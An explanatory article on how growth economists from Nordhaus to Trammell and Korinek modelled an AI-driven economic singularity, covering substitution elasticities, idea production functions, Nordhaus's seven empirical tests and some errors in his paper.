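# How growth economists modelled an AI-driven economic singularity, 2015–2021

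## Growth theory before 2015 and the claim of a coming singularity

An economic singularity is a regime in which the growth rate of an economy's output keeps rising. An economy that grows 2% a year in one decade, 5% in the next and 20% in the one after may be in a singularity, but steady growth of 2% a year does not count, however rich the economy gets. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists had predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would set off a runaway process of this general kind. Between 2015 and 2021, a few academic macroeconomists modelled the prediction using growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades, to work out the conditions under which it would come true.

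William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, opened the discussion in September 2015 with the working paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which doubles output in under four years, and judged that the singularity was not near. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the paper in January 2021. On 13–14 September 2017, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research network, held a conference in Toronto on the economics of AI. Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for the conference. They released the paper that October, and it appeared in the conference volume in May 2019. Philip Trammell of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia surveyed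 the growing literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a working paper they released in October 2020 and revised as recently as September 2025.

### The claim, from Good to Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the core argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The first one, he wrote, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nordhaus quoted the passage fifty years later but ended the quotation just before this condition.

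Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He adopted Good's mechanism and added a comparison to biology. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate the world in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would outpace people by a comparable margin.

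Unlike either man, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was writing at least partly about gross domestic product (GDP). Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, included the size of the economy among the things whose growth accelerates, and described "double" exponential growth, in which the exponent also grows exponentially. He held that the rate of technological change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In his account, growth rates would stay finite, but growth would be steep enough to look vertical. He put the singularity at about 2045. According to a reconstruction by the research group AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he estimated the computing capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 operations a second, expected annual production of computers to match that in the early 2030s, and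 chose the mid-2040s because a year's production would by then exceed that capacity a billionfold. AI Impacts found no clear reason why a billionfold excess, rather than parity, should mark the singularity.

The economist Arnold Kling reasoned in *Kurzweilomics* (2005) that if productivity growth doubled each decade along with innovation, US output per worker would grow 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% a year in the decade to 2025, and average income would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000. Economists at the time routinely forecast growth of about 2% a year. Another economist, Barkley Rosser, objected in a comment at Econlib (2005) that a doubling of innovation need not double productivity growth if research runs into decreasing returns. He pointed out that patents had multiplied for decades while productivity growth had changed little. Growth theorists already had a parameter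 for that disagreement, φ, discussed below.

### Two percent a year

US output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars, computers and the internet spread. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years. Economists saw output per person follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale over this period, while singularity writers saw technology accelerating.

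In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed regularities that he thought any model of growth should reproduce. Output per worker and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) per worker grow at steady rates. The return on capital and the ratio of capital to output show no trend. The shares of national income going to owners of capital (the capital share) and to workers (the labor share) also hold steady. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) pointed out that Kaldor gave no systematic data, and checked his list against American and British figures from 1947 on. For the United States they put the capital stock at about 2.9 times annual GDP, its gross return at about 11% and the labor share at about 68%. These figures are consistent, since 2.9 times 11% gives a capital share of about 32%, the remainder after the labor share.

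They judged that the facts hold as a first approximation, with exceptions. Growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the US labor share has fallen since 1990. The slowdown is evidence against the singularity claim, but the falling labor share is more awkward for economists, because a rising capital share is one expected sign of an approaching singularity.

Economists came to treat consistency with Kaldor's facts as the minimum requirement for a credible growth model, so they looked for equations with a "balanced growth path", along which everything grows at a constant rate. A model in which growth kept accelerating did not meet this requirement. Nordhaus found remarkably little on the singularity in modern macroeconomics, and warned economists that his summary of the computer scientists' case was likely to "read like science fiction".

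### Production, capital and substitution

A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. A common textbook version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K capital and L labor. With 27 machines and 8 workers, output is 3 × 4 = 12 units. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 24, but doubling the machines alone lifts it only to about 15. If competing firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the workers earn 8 of the original 12 units and the owners of the machines earn 4. That one-third share is simply the exponent on K, and it stays at one third however many machines there are.

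Capital accumulates when people save part of output and turn it into machines. Suppose this economy saves a quarter of its output and loses a twentieth of its machines to wear each year. In the first year it builds 3 machines and loses 1.35. As the stock grows, each new machine adds less output than the one before, while losses rise in proportion to the stock. At about 89 machines and 18 units of output, new machines just replace those that wear out, and growth stops.

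Lasting growth therefore has to come from another source, which in the standard model is technology that makes workers more productive. If each worker can do 2% more every year, adding capital remains worthwhile. Output per worker, capital per worker and wages then all rise 2% a year, while the capital-output ratio and the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant. This reproduces Kaldor's facts but doesn't explain why productivity grows 2% a year.

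Much of the later debate turns on how well machines can stand in for people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this: when the price of machines relative to labor falls by 1%, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. Below one, the response is too weak to make up for the lower price, and machines take a shrinking share of spending. Above one, they take a growing share. Economists usually write the relation as a constant-elasticity production function,

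Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ),

so that a negative ρ means a σ below one. At ρ = 0 the formula turns into a Cobb-Douglas function, here with equal shares. Take a single worker and add machines:

| Machines | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | output 1; capital share 50% | output 1; capital share 50% | output 1; capital share 50% |
| 10 | output 1.8; capital share 9% | output 3.2; capital share 50% | output 4.3; capital share 76% |
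| 100 | output 2.0; capital share 1% | output 10; capital share 50% | output 30; capital share 91% |

With σ at one half, output can never exceed 2, even with a million machines, because the lone worker is the bottleneck and collects nearly all the income. With σ at two, output has no ceiling. The worker's share drops from a half to an eleventh, but the worker's pay rises from 0.5 to 2.75 because output grows by more than the share falls. Trammell and Korinek report that most estimates for capital and labor as a whole have put σ below one, so the left-hand column is closest to historical experience. Anyone who argues that cheap machines will lead to explosive growth has to explain why AI would raise σ.

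The right-hand column also leads to the "AK" case. As machines multiply there, output per machine falls at first but never drops below one quarter. In the limit, labor hardly matters and output is proportional to capital, Y = AK, with A equal to ¼. While A stays fixed, growth depends only on saving. If machines don't wear out, an economy with 100 of them makes 25 units, saves a fifth, has 105 machines the next year and keeps growing 5% a year with no new workers or inventions. This steady growth becomes Nordhaus's singularity if technology also keeps raising A, because the growth rate is the saving rate times A. Doubling A turns 5% into 10%, and doubling it again gives 20%.

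### Baumol's cost disease

The same arithmetic applies to what people buy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones such as live performance grow. As farming became much more productive, for example, food became cheap and agriculture's share of GDP fell toward zero. The growing share of slow sectors drags down overall growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

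In a simple two-sector example, productivity grows 10% a year in one sector and not at all in the other, and each sector starts with half of spending. Overall growth is the average of the two rates weighted by spending, so it starts at 5%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two products is one half, the ratio of spending on the fast sector to spending on the slow one shrinks by about 5% a year. Although productivity in the fast sector keeps growing 10% a year, its share of spending falls to 27% after twenty years and about 8% after fifty, and overall growth falls to 2.7% and then below 1%.

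With σ above one the reverse happens, and the fast sector gradually comes to make up almost the whole economy. Baumol read the data as pointing to the slower outcome, which gives growth economists their most general reason for caution about AI. Growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what Aghion and colleagues call weak links, activities that are "essential and yet hard to improve".

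### How ideas produce ideas

None of this explains where technology comes from. In the 1980s and 1990s economists began to treat it as a product of research, and wrote an idea production function for it:

new knowledge per year = θ × B^φ × R^λ.

Here B is the existing stock of knowledge, R is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, usually between zero and one, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ, the research feedback parameter, describes how existing knowledge affects the production of new knowledge. Dividing by B gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is proportional to B^(φ−1) for a given number of researchers. As B grows, this rate falls if φ is below one, stays constant if φ equals one and rises if φ is above one.

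If knowledge initially grows at 2% a year and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate once knowledge has doubled depends on φ. It falls to 1.4% if φ is 0.5 and to 1% if φ is 0, stays at 2% if φ is 1, and rises to 4% if φ is 2. When φ is 2, the first doubling of knowledge takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25. The intervals keep halving and add up to 50 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite stock of knowledge.

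Trammell and Korinek, following Aghion and colleagues, call infinite output at a finite date a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates also rise without bound but stay finite at every date. Knowledge grows this way if φ is 1 and the number of researchers keeps growing. If λ is also 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, a 2% growth rate becomes 4% after about 70 years and 8% after 140. Physics rules out infinite output, as Trammell and Korinek say, and probably endless exponential growth too. The practical question is whether an economy could follow such a path for a while before land, energy or something else holds it back.

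Paul Romer's 1990 model set φ at one, so a constant number of researchers could sustain steady growth. Charles Jones, later a co-author of the 2017 AI paper, objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth had not. He concluded that φ must be below one. In his version, the long-run growth rate of knowledge equals λ times the growth rate of the research workforce, divided by 1 − φ. If λ is one, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows 1% a year, knowledge grows 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, knowledge eventually stops growing too. A later estimate by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek cite, put φ at −2.1, meaning that past discoveries make the next ones much harder to find. At that value, keeping growth at 2% while knowledge doubles takes more than eight times as many researchers.

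This was a more exact form of Rosser's objection, and for human researchers the evidence favored it. But Good's argument concerns research done by machines, whose number need not follow human population growth.

### Simon, Hanson and Sandberg

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, had considered that world in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), which appeared the same year as Good's paper. Nordhaus quotes him as believing that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time". Yet Simon expected a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity".

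Simon based his argument on prices. Suppose a dollar's worth of output costs 68 cents in wages and 32 cents in payments to capital. An invention that halves the labor required cuts the cost to 66 cents, and competition then pushes up wages or interest rates until cost again equals price. Simon thought that savers would supply capital at a nearly constant interest rate, so almost the whole gain would go to wages, which double in this example. Nordhaus traced the mistake to Simon's further assumption that capital's share of income would stay about constant. If machines can duplicate workers, the share need not stay constant, and Nordhaus thought productivity would probably accelerate a great deal.

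Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, built the first of these precursors to resemble the later models. He announced it online in September 1998 and described it more fully in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output in the model comes from labor, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, and wages rise because ordinary computers complement people. Once computers become cheap enough, investors build machine workers as long as doing so is profitable.

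Hanson gave labor an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. He assumed that population grows 1.5% a year, general technical progress adds 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Before the switch, output grows 4.3% a year. This is the sum of technical progress (1%), the contribution of population (0.25 × 1.5%) and that of cheaper computers (0.02 × 35%), divided by 0.48 to allow for the extra capital that growth finances. After the switch, labor gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The computer term becomes 0.27 × 35%, the divisor falls to 0.23, and growth jumps to 45% a year, doubling output every eighteen months. Wages fall along with computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live, although people who own a constant fraction of capital could still grow rich. If customers insist on human service in some jobs,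 so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise with it.

This economy's 45% growth rate is far above Nordhaus's threshold, but the rate jumps once and then stays constant. To avoid faster-than-exponential growth, Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together. He also let technology improve at a fixed pace so that nobody could attribute the result to exotic assumptions. When he let technology improve with production experience instead, cutting human labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to leave the model with no steady growth rate.

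Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found the same avoidance across the field. His *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a conference paper that became a book chapter in 2013, lists nine meanings of "singularity", from accelerating change to infinite progress in finite time. He notes that few if any writers believe in the last. The paper also collects equations whose solutions become infinite in finite time. In one, from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985, machines of near-human ability join computer scientists in their work and shorten the time it takes computing to double in power. Growth becomes infinite in under five years or in more than twenty, depending on how much money goes into AI.

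Sandberg observed that economists publishing growth models usually seemed to pick equations for knowledge that ruled such results out. He thought this was a poor reason to reject φ above one, because a model can describe the approach to a transition well even if it breaks down at the transition. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, contains singularities and still predicts the motion of the planets. This is a fair defense of studying explosive equations, but it is not evidence that φ is above one. Trammell and Korinek pointed out that most of the models in Sandberg's overview do not spell out how AI, or any other particular technology, would enter a standard account of production, wages and saving.

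## Nordhaus's model: can information replace other inputs?

Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. Singularity writers extended that trend and expected the whole economy to speed up with it. Nordhaus objected that people cannot eat electronic output, and that producing most goods and services takes labor, energy and materials as well as information. Cheaper computing therefore raises growth only if buyers respond to the lower price by using so much more information that they spend a larger share of their money on it. This happens only when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information and everything else is above one.

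He applied this condition to consumers choosing between goods, and then to firms choosing between inputs.

### What consumers buy

The demand-side model has two goods, which he called information and handicrafts, and a single input that produces both. Productivity grows at a rate h1 in information and h2 in handicrafts. Competition passes the gains on to buyers, so the price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h1 − h2. For each 1% fall in that relative price, consumers raise their relative purchases of information by σ percent, so the relative quantity grows at σ(h1 − h2). Spending is price times quantity, which means that the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at the rate

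σ(h1 − h2) − (h1 − h2) = (σ − 1)(h1 − h2).

Nordhaus gave an example in which σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. The ratio then rises by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5% a year, and while information is a small part of spending, its share rises at nearly the same rate. He compared this with computers, whose price had been falling about 10% a year relative to other consumption. Computers made up 2.0% of spending in 2000, and the formula predicts 2.6% a decade later, almost exactly the actual share.

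The effect on growth is tiny. Total consumption would grow 1.26% a year at the end of the decade instead of 1.20%. The difference is the change in information's share of spending (0.6 percentage points) times the ten-point gap in productivity growth. At this pace, information would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

With σ below one, the formula gives a negative result, which is Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus called the opposite case "cost euphoria", in which consumers shift toward the fast-improving sector and overall growth rises. But overall growth is an average of the sectors' growth rates, so it cannot exceed the rate in the fastest sector. In the example, the ceiling is 10% a year, half his threshold for a singularity. If productivity in information grew 53% a year, the ceiling would be well above the threshold, but growth would still level off at that ceiling.

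In the 2015 working paper, Nordhaus nonetheless described this as one of two routes to a singularity. In a revision dated January 2017, he withdrew that description and said that unbounded growth can come only from the supply side, where the fast-improving product is also used to make more of itself.

### What firms use

On the supply side, Nordhaus took the standard growth model and changed the kind of technical progress in it. Output is

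Y = F(AK, L),

where K is information capital and A is how much work each unit of it does. L is usefully thought of as labor, but it also stands for every other input, including ordinary buildings and machines. All progress is "capital-augmenting", which means that it raises A: when A doubles, one computer does the work of two. A grows at a constant rate h and L at a constant rate n. The economy saves a fixed fraction s of its output, turns the savings into new capital, and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear each year.

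The growth rate of output, g, is the average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of income. Writing α for the capital share,

g = α × [h + s(Y/K) − δ] + (1 − α) × n.

The term in square brackets is the growth rate of effective capital. Each machine improves at rate h, investment adds new machines at rate s(Y/K), and wear removes them at rate δ. When effective capital grows faster than labor, σ determines how α changes, just as it determined the share of spending on information in the consumer's case.

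If σ is below one, the capital share falls toward zero, so the term in square brackets has almost no weight and g approaches n. Output then grows only as fast as the workforce, and output per worker stops rising. This holds even if computers keep improving at 10% or 50% a year.

If σ equals one, α stays constant. On a steady path capital grows at the same rate as output, so the equation becomes g = α(h + g) + (1 − α)n, which gives

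g = n + hα/(1 − α).

With a capital share of one third and h at 10%, output per worker grows 5% a year. That rate is far above any in the American record, but it stays constant.

If σ is above one, the capital share rises toward 100% and labor drops out of the equation. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, so Y = cAK for some constant c. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, equals cA and grows at rate h. Setting α to one gives

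g = h + s(Y/K) − δ, with Y/K growing exponentially.

This is the AK economy from the previous section with A rising. With h at 10%, Y/K doubles about every seven years. If the saving rate is constant, the ratio of investment to capital doubles just as fast. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion.

The next table shows one economy under four values of σ. The workforce is constant, capital improves 10% a year, people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. At the start, capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income.

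| σ | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| 1.25 | 3.9% | 6.9% | 12.7% | 27.9% |

Growth passes 20% a year after a little over 50 years if σ is 1.25, and after about 95 years if it is 1.1. If σ is exactly 1, growth never reaches that rate. Yet after two decades, the growth rates with σ at 1 and at 1.1 differ by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. This makes the model difficult to use for forecasting, because Nordhaus judged from the available estimates that σ between labor and capital is close to 1 but could not say whether it is above or below.

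### The simulation

Nordhaus found the accelerating case so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor a matter for "distant millennia". He held labor constant, let capital improve 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year at about the time the capital share passed 80%. After about 70 years, growth passed 200% a year, the top of his chart. The 2017 revision added that the acceleration would take much longer if capital grew more slowly.

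Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year by year 80, even as labor's share of income was vanishing. In the model, with a constant workforce and a constant σ, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output, or four fifths as fast when σ is 1.25. Workers therefore fall steadily behind the owners of capital while getting richer at an accelerating rate. In the bottom row of the table above, their share of income falls from 67% to 17% over sixty years, while their pay rises about two hundredfold.

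All the acceleration in Nordhaus's model comes from substitution and reinvestment. The model has no idea production function, and machines don't design better machines as they do in Good's intelligence explosion. As Hanson remarked in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes". Hanson thought the paper set a good standard for later work, but he also pointed out that this is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. Evidence that σ is too low for Nordhaus's mechanism would not count against Good's, at least if machines took over research while people still did much of the other work.

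### One number for every other input

The model keeps things simple by treating everything except information capital as one slow-growing input. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, doubted that physical capital would keep growing slowly while information capital came to dominate, though he did not think this changed the conclusion much. The doubt seems right. An economy growing 20% a year could also build factories and power stations much faster, and ruling this out makes the bottleneck look tighter than it is. But the model's single σ also has to cover land and minerals, which investment cannot multiply in the same way.

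Nordhaus considered the objection that energy and materials would stop the acceleration. He replied that the amount needed per unit of output can fall, perhaps as fast as output rises, and used computing as his example. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew about 150 kilowatts, while a modern desktop draws about 75 watts. The energy needed for each calculation has fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion. But nobody doubted that computing had progressed rapidly, and the example doesn't show that farms or steelworks could cut their needs at anything like that rate.

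σ might also change as AI improved. An early reader told Nordhaus that machines had learned to fly and to do complex calculations without making people obsolete. Nordhaus answered that earlier inventions multiplied human work, whereas a singularity would replace human intelligence. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none, as with a drone, makes labor productivity infinite. If he is right, an elasticity estimated while production still needs people may be a poor guide to what happens when it doesn't. His simulation leaves out this possibility because it keeps σ at 1.25 throughout.

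### Do interest rates fall to zero?

Two claims in Nordhaus's 2015 working paper are the opposite of what his equations imply. He wrote that as growth accelerates, the return on capital and real interest rates "fall to zero". He added that the economist Thomas Piketty's condition for growing inequality, a return on capital (r) higher than the growth rate (g), "definitely will not hold".

In a competitive economy the owners of capital receive the fraction α of output. Each unit of capital therefore earns α(Y/K) a year, or α(Y/K) − δ after wear. In the accelerating case α rises toward one and Y/K grows exponentially, so the return rises without limit. Once α is close to one, subtracting the growth rate from the return leaves

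r − g = (1 − s)(Y/K) − h.

With a saving rate of 20% and h at 10%, the return on capital exceeds the growth rate whenever capital is worth less than eight years of output. The American capital stock is worth about three years of output, and in the model the ratio of capital to output eventually shrinks by about 10% a year. In the table's bottom row, the return on capital starts at 6% and reaches 18% after 20 years, 43% after 40 and 114% after 60, and it is above the growth rate at each of these dates.

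Accounting for obsolescence does not make the remark correct. If only new machines contain the latest improvements, old ones lose roughly another 10% of their value each year as better models undercut them. But that loss stays at about ten percentage points a year, while the gross return keeps doubling.

The slip may come from John Maynard Keynes, whom Nordhaus was discussing. Keynes expected capital to become so abundant that its return would fall almost to zero, causing the "euthanasia of the rentier". Nordhaus correctly observed that this describes an economy with σ below one, where the capital share also goes to zero. He then discussed σ above one, where the capital share goes to 100%, and spoke of the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", but he kept Keynes's claim that the return on capital vanishes. If 5% of capital wears out each year, a capital share of 100% and a net return of zero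 can occur together only when capital is worth twenty years of output.

He may instead have meant the return on a fixed amount of computing power. With σ at 1.25 and an initial capital share of one third, that return does fall, to about 1% of its starting level. But a lender supplies money, which buys more computing power every year, and the return on the money rises.

Savers' behavior also points to higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) showed that under standard asset pricing theory, an expectation of rapid AI-driven growth would raise real interest rates a great deal, because people who expect to be much richer save less now. Nordhaus's fixed saving rate leaves out this effect. It also hides a difficulty with combining a zero return and an economy in which capital earns all the income. Brian Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital accumulation can eliminate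 labor's share only if the return always covers depreciation plus what savers require to postpone consumption. If the return fell to zero, people who chose how much to save would stop accumulating capital long before it took all the income.

Digital progress can lower interest rates under other assumptions. Seth Benzell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author built a model with a third input, "genius", which is in fixed supply and strongly complements capital and labor. Improving either capital or labor can then reduce both wages and interest rates, because the scarcity of genius limits growth and the gains go to those who supply it. In Nordhaus's accelerating case, no such bottleneck limits growth.

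In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped the sentence about r and g but kept the claim that interest rates fall to zero.

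## Nordhaus's tests and what the data show now

Estimates of σ could not settle which of his model's forecasts applies, so Nordhaus looked for early signs of acceleration. On the accelerating path, several entries in the national accounts should change long before growth reaches 20% a year. In the 2015 working paper, he derived seven such predictions and checked them against US data, hoping the tests would serve as a "running scoreboard" for later years.

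### The seven tests of 2015

One test concerns what consumers buy, and the other six concern production.

| Prediction if a singularity is approaching | US data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper | Consumption by category, 1929–2013 | Spending shifted slightly toward goods that got dearer | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Private business, 1949–2014 | Average of 1.3% a year, drifting slightly down | Negative |
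| Capital's share of income rises | Whole economy and nonfarm business, 1948–2013 | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an accelerating rate | Price of private capital relative to wages, 1960–2012 | Fell 1.4% a year to 1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Quality-adjusted private capital relative to business output, 1960–2012 | Ratio fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same three periods | Negative |
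| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Shares of private capital in 1960, 1990 and 2012 | Software rose from 0% to 0.7% and 1.6%; information equipment went from 1.8% to 4.5% and 3.7% | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | Real compensation in the whole economy, 1960–2013 | 1.8% a year to 1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

For the consumer test, Nordhaus used official data on 89 categories of consumption. He regressed the change in spending in each category against the change in its relative price. In the two-good model, the coefficient equals 1 − σ, so a positive coefficient means demand is inelastic and buyers spend less on a good as it gets cheaper. The coefficient for 1929–2012 as a whole was 0.44, which implies a σ of 0.56. Pooling four shorter periods gave a coefficient of 0.19, or a σ of 0.81. Both coefficients are only just statistically significant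 at the 5% level.

For 1990–2013, the years in which computers and the internet spread, the coefficient was −0.17, which implies a σ of 1.17. The singularity claim requires a σ above one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of one. Six categories of information technology showed no consistent relationship between falling prices and spending shares. The price of information equipment fell 21% a year and its share of spending grew, but video equipment lost share while its price fell 11% a year. Changes in the mix of spending had little effect on growth. In a group of well-measured industries, they lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or by only 0.015 points excluding gasoline.

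The productivity test uses multifactor productivity, also called total factor productivity. Its growth is the growth in output left after subtracting the growth of labor and capital. Productivity grew slightly more slowly after 1990 than before. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus extended the record back to 1890. Productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, and averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014.

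The count of five negative results to two positive ones overstates the case against acceleration, because the negative tests overlap. Wages tend to follow productivity, and an accounting identity links the capital-output ratio to capital prices. Nordhaus also thought that the two positive tests, of capital's share and of information capital, were perhaps the most useful. Both compare sums of money, so errors in price indexes hardly affect them.

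Nordhaus also applied the capital-share test to national defense, which he thought had gone further than any other sector outside technology in substituting information technology for other inputs. The share of US defense spending that went to compensation had risen slightly over two decades, the opposite of what automation would produce. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson counted only the six production tests and regarded four as failed. He asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fits the data better.

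### Projecting the positive trends

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The actual share was near 40% and had been rising 0.47 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80% in 85 years, which puts the singularity around 2100. Nordhaus gave a margin of twenty years either way, depending on the sample period. That margin looks too narrow, since he reported a slower pace of about 0.2 points a year since 1990, at which the share would take 200 years to reach 80%.

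A straight line also doesn't fit his model. In the economy tabulated in the previous section, with σ at 1.25, the capital share starts at one third and at first rises 0.52 percentage points a year, close to the pace Nordhaus measured. At that constant pace, the share would reach 80% after 90 years. In the model it takes less than 60, because faster growth raises investment, which makes effective capital grow faster too. If Nordhaus's mechanism had caused the measured rise, his date would be decades too late.

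Information technology probably did not cause most of the rise in capital's share. The capital share in Nordhaus's model covers only information capital, while the measured share covers all capital and, in practice, all income except employee compensation, including depreciation, mineral royalties and proprietors' earnings. Information equipment and software made up only about 5% of private capital in 2012. Nordhaus noted that housing or measurement error might explain a substantial part of the increase, citing work by Matthew Rognlie and by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin. He concluded that only further research could establish a link to information technology. Automation of ordinary production can also raise capital's share without making growth accelerate, as the models in the next section show.

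His projection for information capital is weaker still. He defined it as information equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research. Its share of private capital rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. At that average growth rate, the share would reach 80% around 2150, consistent with his estimate of more than a century. But most of the increase came before 1990, when the share was already 9.1%. The 80% threshold also comes from the simulation, where it refers to capital's share of income, not information capital's share of the capital stock.

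### The revised list

In a January 2017 revision, before the paper appeared in a journal, Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital prices and wages. He also stopped counting the consumer test, because he no longer believed that demand alone could produce unbounded growth. He added tests of whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds one and whether measurement errors are hiding rapid progress. This left six tests, all on the production side. He scored the elasticity test as ambiguous and three others as negative, and the same two tests were weakly positive as before.

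*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that monitors such indicators, attributes the same six tests to Nordhaus's 2021 journal article. There, he called his conclusion tentative and presented the tests as a source of early warning.

The elasticity test goes straight to the number on which the whole model depends. Earlier estimates that Nordhaus reviewed range from 0.7, which Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found for US manufacturing, to about 1.25, from work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman on the worldwide fall in labor's share. His own estimates for US business depend on one assumption:

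| Period | σ if the relative efficiency of capital and labor is constant | σ if it follows a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Nordhaus did not choose between the columns, but the assumptions of his growth model favor the right-hand one. The model assumes that capital becomes more efficient every year while labor does not, and the right-hand column allows for that kind of steady trend. Every estimate in that column is below one, the range in which his model predicts stagnation. The evidence is not decisive, because most of the gaps lose statistical significance once he corrects for errors that persist from year to year. On the model's assumptions, though, the estimates count against a singularity more than the score of "ambiguous" suggests.

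He also estimated how readily information capital replaces other capital. For 1929–2015, the elasticity was about 1.6 for information equipment and 3.5 for intellectual property. For 2000–2015, it was only 0.7 for information equipment and 0.6 for computers, though it stayed above one for intellectual property, at 1.3. Computers kept getting cheaper in those years, but businesses did not buy enough of them to maintain computers' share of the capital stock.

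### Could the statistics hide an acceleration?

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If he was right, the productivity and wage tests might be negative only because statisticians were measuring the wrong things.

In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus first answered that errors in measuring the technology businesses buy mostly show up elsewhere in the accounts. For example, an airline might get better software than the statistics record and run its fleet more efficiently. It then produces more from the same recorded inputs, and the gain appears as airline productivity. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so a serious gap could only be in the 23% that consumers bought, worth about 2.5% of GDP.

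Nordhaus supposed that official figures understate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percentage points a year, which he regarded as an upper bound. He concluded that the figures understate productivity growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points, but 10 points on 2.5% of GDP is 0.25 points. The mistake remains in the 2017 revision, although Nordhaus did a similar calculation correctly in the same appendix, where an error of 2 points a year in a category worth 2.3% of consumer spending comes to 0.05 points.

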